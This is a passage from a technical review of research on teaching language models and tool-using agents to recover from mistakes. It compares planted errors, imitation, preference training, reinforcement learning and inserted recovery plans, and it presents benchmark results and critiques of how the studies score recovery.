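Wrong starts seem to become less useful for training as the model improves. Training for longer on the same set never beat the 44.5% average, but collecting new failures from the improved model and training on those raised it to 45.0%. Collecting failures also took 3.32 billion tokens to find the nearly solved problems and 1.94 billion to choose the cuts, though the researchers describe shortcuts that would save most of these tokens.

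### Recovery can change without any planted mistakes

Li and Goyal found that a model can learn poor recovery from training data that contains no wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to imitate the reasoning of three larger models, AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B. AM-Thinking-32B had recovered from only a third of the inserted digressions. The training data included only reasoning that had led to a correct answer. After about 300 training steps, the models that imitated AM-Thinking-32B recovered significantly less often than the others, although all scored about the same on ordinary problems. Li and Goyal conclude that the weakness comes from the style of the reasoning, not its correctness.

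Imitation stopped helping after step 400, so Li and Goyal then switched the AM-Thinking students to reinforcement learning on ordinary maths problems with no planted mistakes. Recovery improved by 15.3% to 28.9% and benchmark scores by 5.4% to 7.6%, and the students caught up with those of the other two teachers. Li and Goyal suggest that a model trained by imitation sees only successes, while reinforcement learning also exposes it to its own failed attempts, but they haven't tested this explanation.

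Li and Goyal's result seems to conflict with that of Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, whose model gained no robustness from ordinary reinforcement learning, even on problems it failed half the time. However, the two studies test recovery differently. Li and Goyal insert digressions, while Kim, Shrestha and colleagues have the model continue its own wrong solutions. Li and Goyal also chose students that were poor at recovery, so they had more room to improve.

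Li and Goyal's results are also a reason for caution about any single trained model. When they trained 3-billion-parameter models on 600 or 800 selected examples, recovery varied widely between checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training) with similar benchmark scores. With 8,000 or more examples, recovery was much more stable.

### Preferring a correction to a mistake

Preference training falls between imitation and reinforcement learning. The developer supplies a better and a worse continuation of the same history, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common form. The model doesn't have to act in an environment, and the developer doesn't need a program that scores outcomes.

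*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) applies this to faulty prefixes in mathematics. Each history ends in a wrong step from an existing dataset. The better continuation flags the error and gives the right step, while the worse one continues from it. Seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters first learned to prefer right steps to wrong ones after a correct history, then practised on 8,416 faulty prefixes.

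After both stages, average accuracy rose by 1.11 points on MATH (competition problems) and 0.69 points on GSM8K. Averaging the published figures for models that had only the first stage gives gains of 0.90 points on MATH and 0.31 on GSM8K, so the second stage, practice on faulty prefixes, added about 0.2 and 0.4 points. One model, Qwen2-7B-SFT, also practised on faulty prefixes without the first stage, and its MATH accuracy fell slightly, from 53.9% to 53.1%.

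Flagging more errors didn't make models more accurate, either. The researchers compared training on faulty prefixes with two earlier methods, LEMMA and S²R, on Llama-3.1-8B. The model trained with S²R flagged 54.6% of its wrong steps and solved 48.7% of MATH problems, while the model trained on faulty prefixes flagged 33.2% and solved 51.0%. Llama-3.1-8B had solved 50.4% before either kind of training, so a model can learn to flag more of its errors and still solve fewer problems.

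*Agentic-DPO* applies preference training to agents that use tools. At each step of an expert's recorded run, the model being trained generates four possible actions. The most likely one that differs from the expert's becomes the rejected action, so the model trains against mistakes it would plausibly make. In some of the histories, the researchers also insert a harmless failed call of the kind described earlier and leave the expert's next action unchanged.

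The researchers measured what this addition contributes by training without it. The second test in the table changes the setting but not the right action, for example by renaming tools, adding irrelevant ones or removing their descriptions.

| Model | Training | Standard test | Altered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | With inserted mistakes | 90.9% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Without | 89.2% | 78.5% |
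| Gemma3-4B | With inserted mistakes | 76.5% | 72.8% |
| Gemma3-4B | Without | 76.1% | 65.3% |

The gains of 7 and 7.5 points on the altered test are sizeable. The inserted mistakes made the agents more robust to unfamiliar tool lists and prompts, perhaps only because they made the training histories more varied. Neither test puts a mistake into the agent's history, so whether the agents also recovered more often from a wrong call is unknown. The inserted mistakes are also easy to notice, since the tool reports the failure.

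### Is it the source of the errors or the training method?

Wu, Kapur and colleagues used planted errors and imitation, while Kim, Shrestha and colleagues used a model's own errors and reinforcement learning, so their studies differ in both error source and training method. The grid below shows which combinations these five studies cover.

| Mistakes in the training histories | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
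|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, or from an existing dataset | Poor transfer to natural errors | Small gains in accuracy; recovery in agents not measured | – |
| The model's own | – | – | Smaller losses after a wrong start |
| None | Students inherit their teacher's weakness | – | Large gains after digressions; none after the model's own wrong starts |

The evidence is stronger that the source of the errors matters. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues kept the algorithm and the problems the same and changed only the starting point, and recovery improved only when training began from the model's own wrong reasoning. Fresh failures gave a small extra gain, which also suggests that the source matters.

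The training method probably matters too. Li and Goyal's student models improved under reinforcement learning after imitation had stopped helping, but that experiment had no planted mistakes, so it can't show how either method would use them. Imitation also teaches one fixed response, while reinforcement learning rewards any response that leads to the right answer.

The results may differ partly because the studies define success differently. Wu, Kapur and colleagues required the model to admit the mistake explicitly and then immediately give the right step. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues counted any right final answer, even if the model solved the problem again without mentioning the mistake. Their model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1, which often reconsiders its own work, whereas the models trained on planted errors had to learn to do this from scratch. Model size probably doesn't explain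 the difference, because the models in both studies had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

Two missing experiments would settle whether practice on prefilled mistakes teaches recovery. One would train a model with reinforcement learning from planted errors, and the other would train it to imitate corrections to its own errors. Wu, Kapur and colleagues considered using the model's own errors but decided against it, because that would require an accurate checker and come close to the reinforcement learning they were trying to avoid.

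An agent version of the successful experiment would collect runs in which the agent itself cancelled the wrong order, restart it just after the mistake, and reward it only if order 4417 ends up active and order 4471 cancelled. Each attempt would need its own copy of the shop's database as the mistake left it, which is harder than checking a maths answer. None of these five studies attempted this.

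### Planting a recovery plan instead

Developers can't always retrain an agent, so Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) tried to improve recovery while the agent is running. Their method, ReIn (short for Reasoning Inception), prefills a recovery plan instead of a mistake. A separate model reads the conversation, checks it against a list of known problems, and writes the plan. The harness inserts the plan into the agent's history as the agent's own thought, and the agent continues from there.

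ReIn was tested on customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline, each with a prefilled mistake. The customer makes an ambiguous or unsupported request, the agent misunderstands it or promises something impossible in a scripted reply, and the customer complains vaguely or asks for confirmation. Without a plan, the agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, succeeded in almost none of the ambiguous cases and about 20% of the unsupported ones. Success rates rose with plans from every model that wrote them, including one with only 3 billion parameters. In the shop conversations, ReIn also did better than adding recovery instructions to the system prompt or having the agent critique and revise its reply.

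The researchers repeated only one condition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with plans written by the same model. Across three runs, it still succeeded in only 18.5%, 25.9% and 25.9% of the airline conversations with ambiguous requests.

These gains are weak evidence that an agent can correct itself, because the separate model finds the mistake and chooses a plan for fixing it, which the agent only has to carry out. The separate model works from a list of error types and matching plans that the researchers wrote, and in the main test it stepped in on the turn immediately after the prefilled mistake.

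The scoring also favours ReIn. In ambiguous cases, the agent has to file an internal report as well as meet the customer's goal, but the researchers added the reporting tool themselves and didn't mention it in the agent's system prompt. An agent that apologised and fixed the problem without filing a report would count as a failure, which may account for much of the near-zero score without a plan.

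Agents do not always follow even a plan inserted into their own reasoning. When the plan was to begin the reply with "Sorry for the inconvenience" and involved no recovery tool, the success rate was 0%. Kim, Nam and colleagues attribute this to the agent prioritizing its system prompt over the inserted thought, and recommend pairing each plan with a tool that carries it out.
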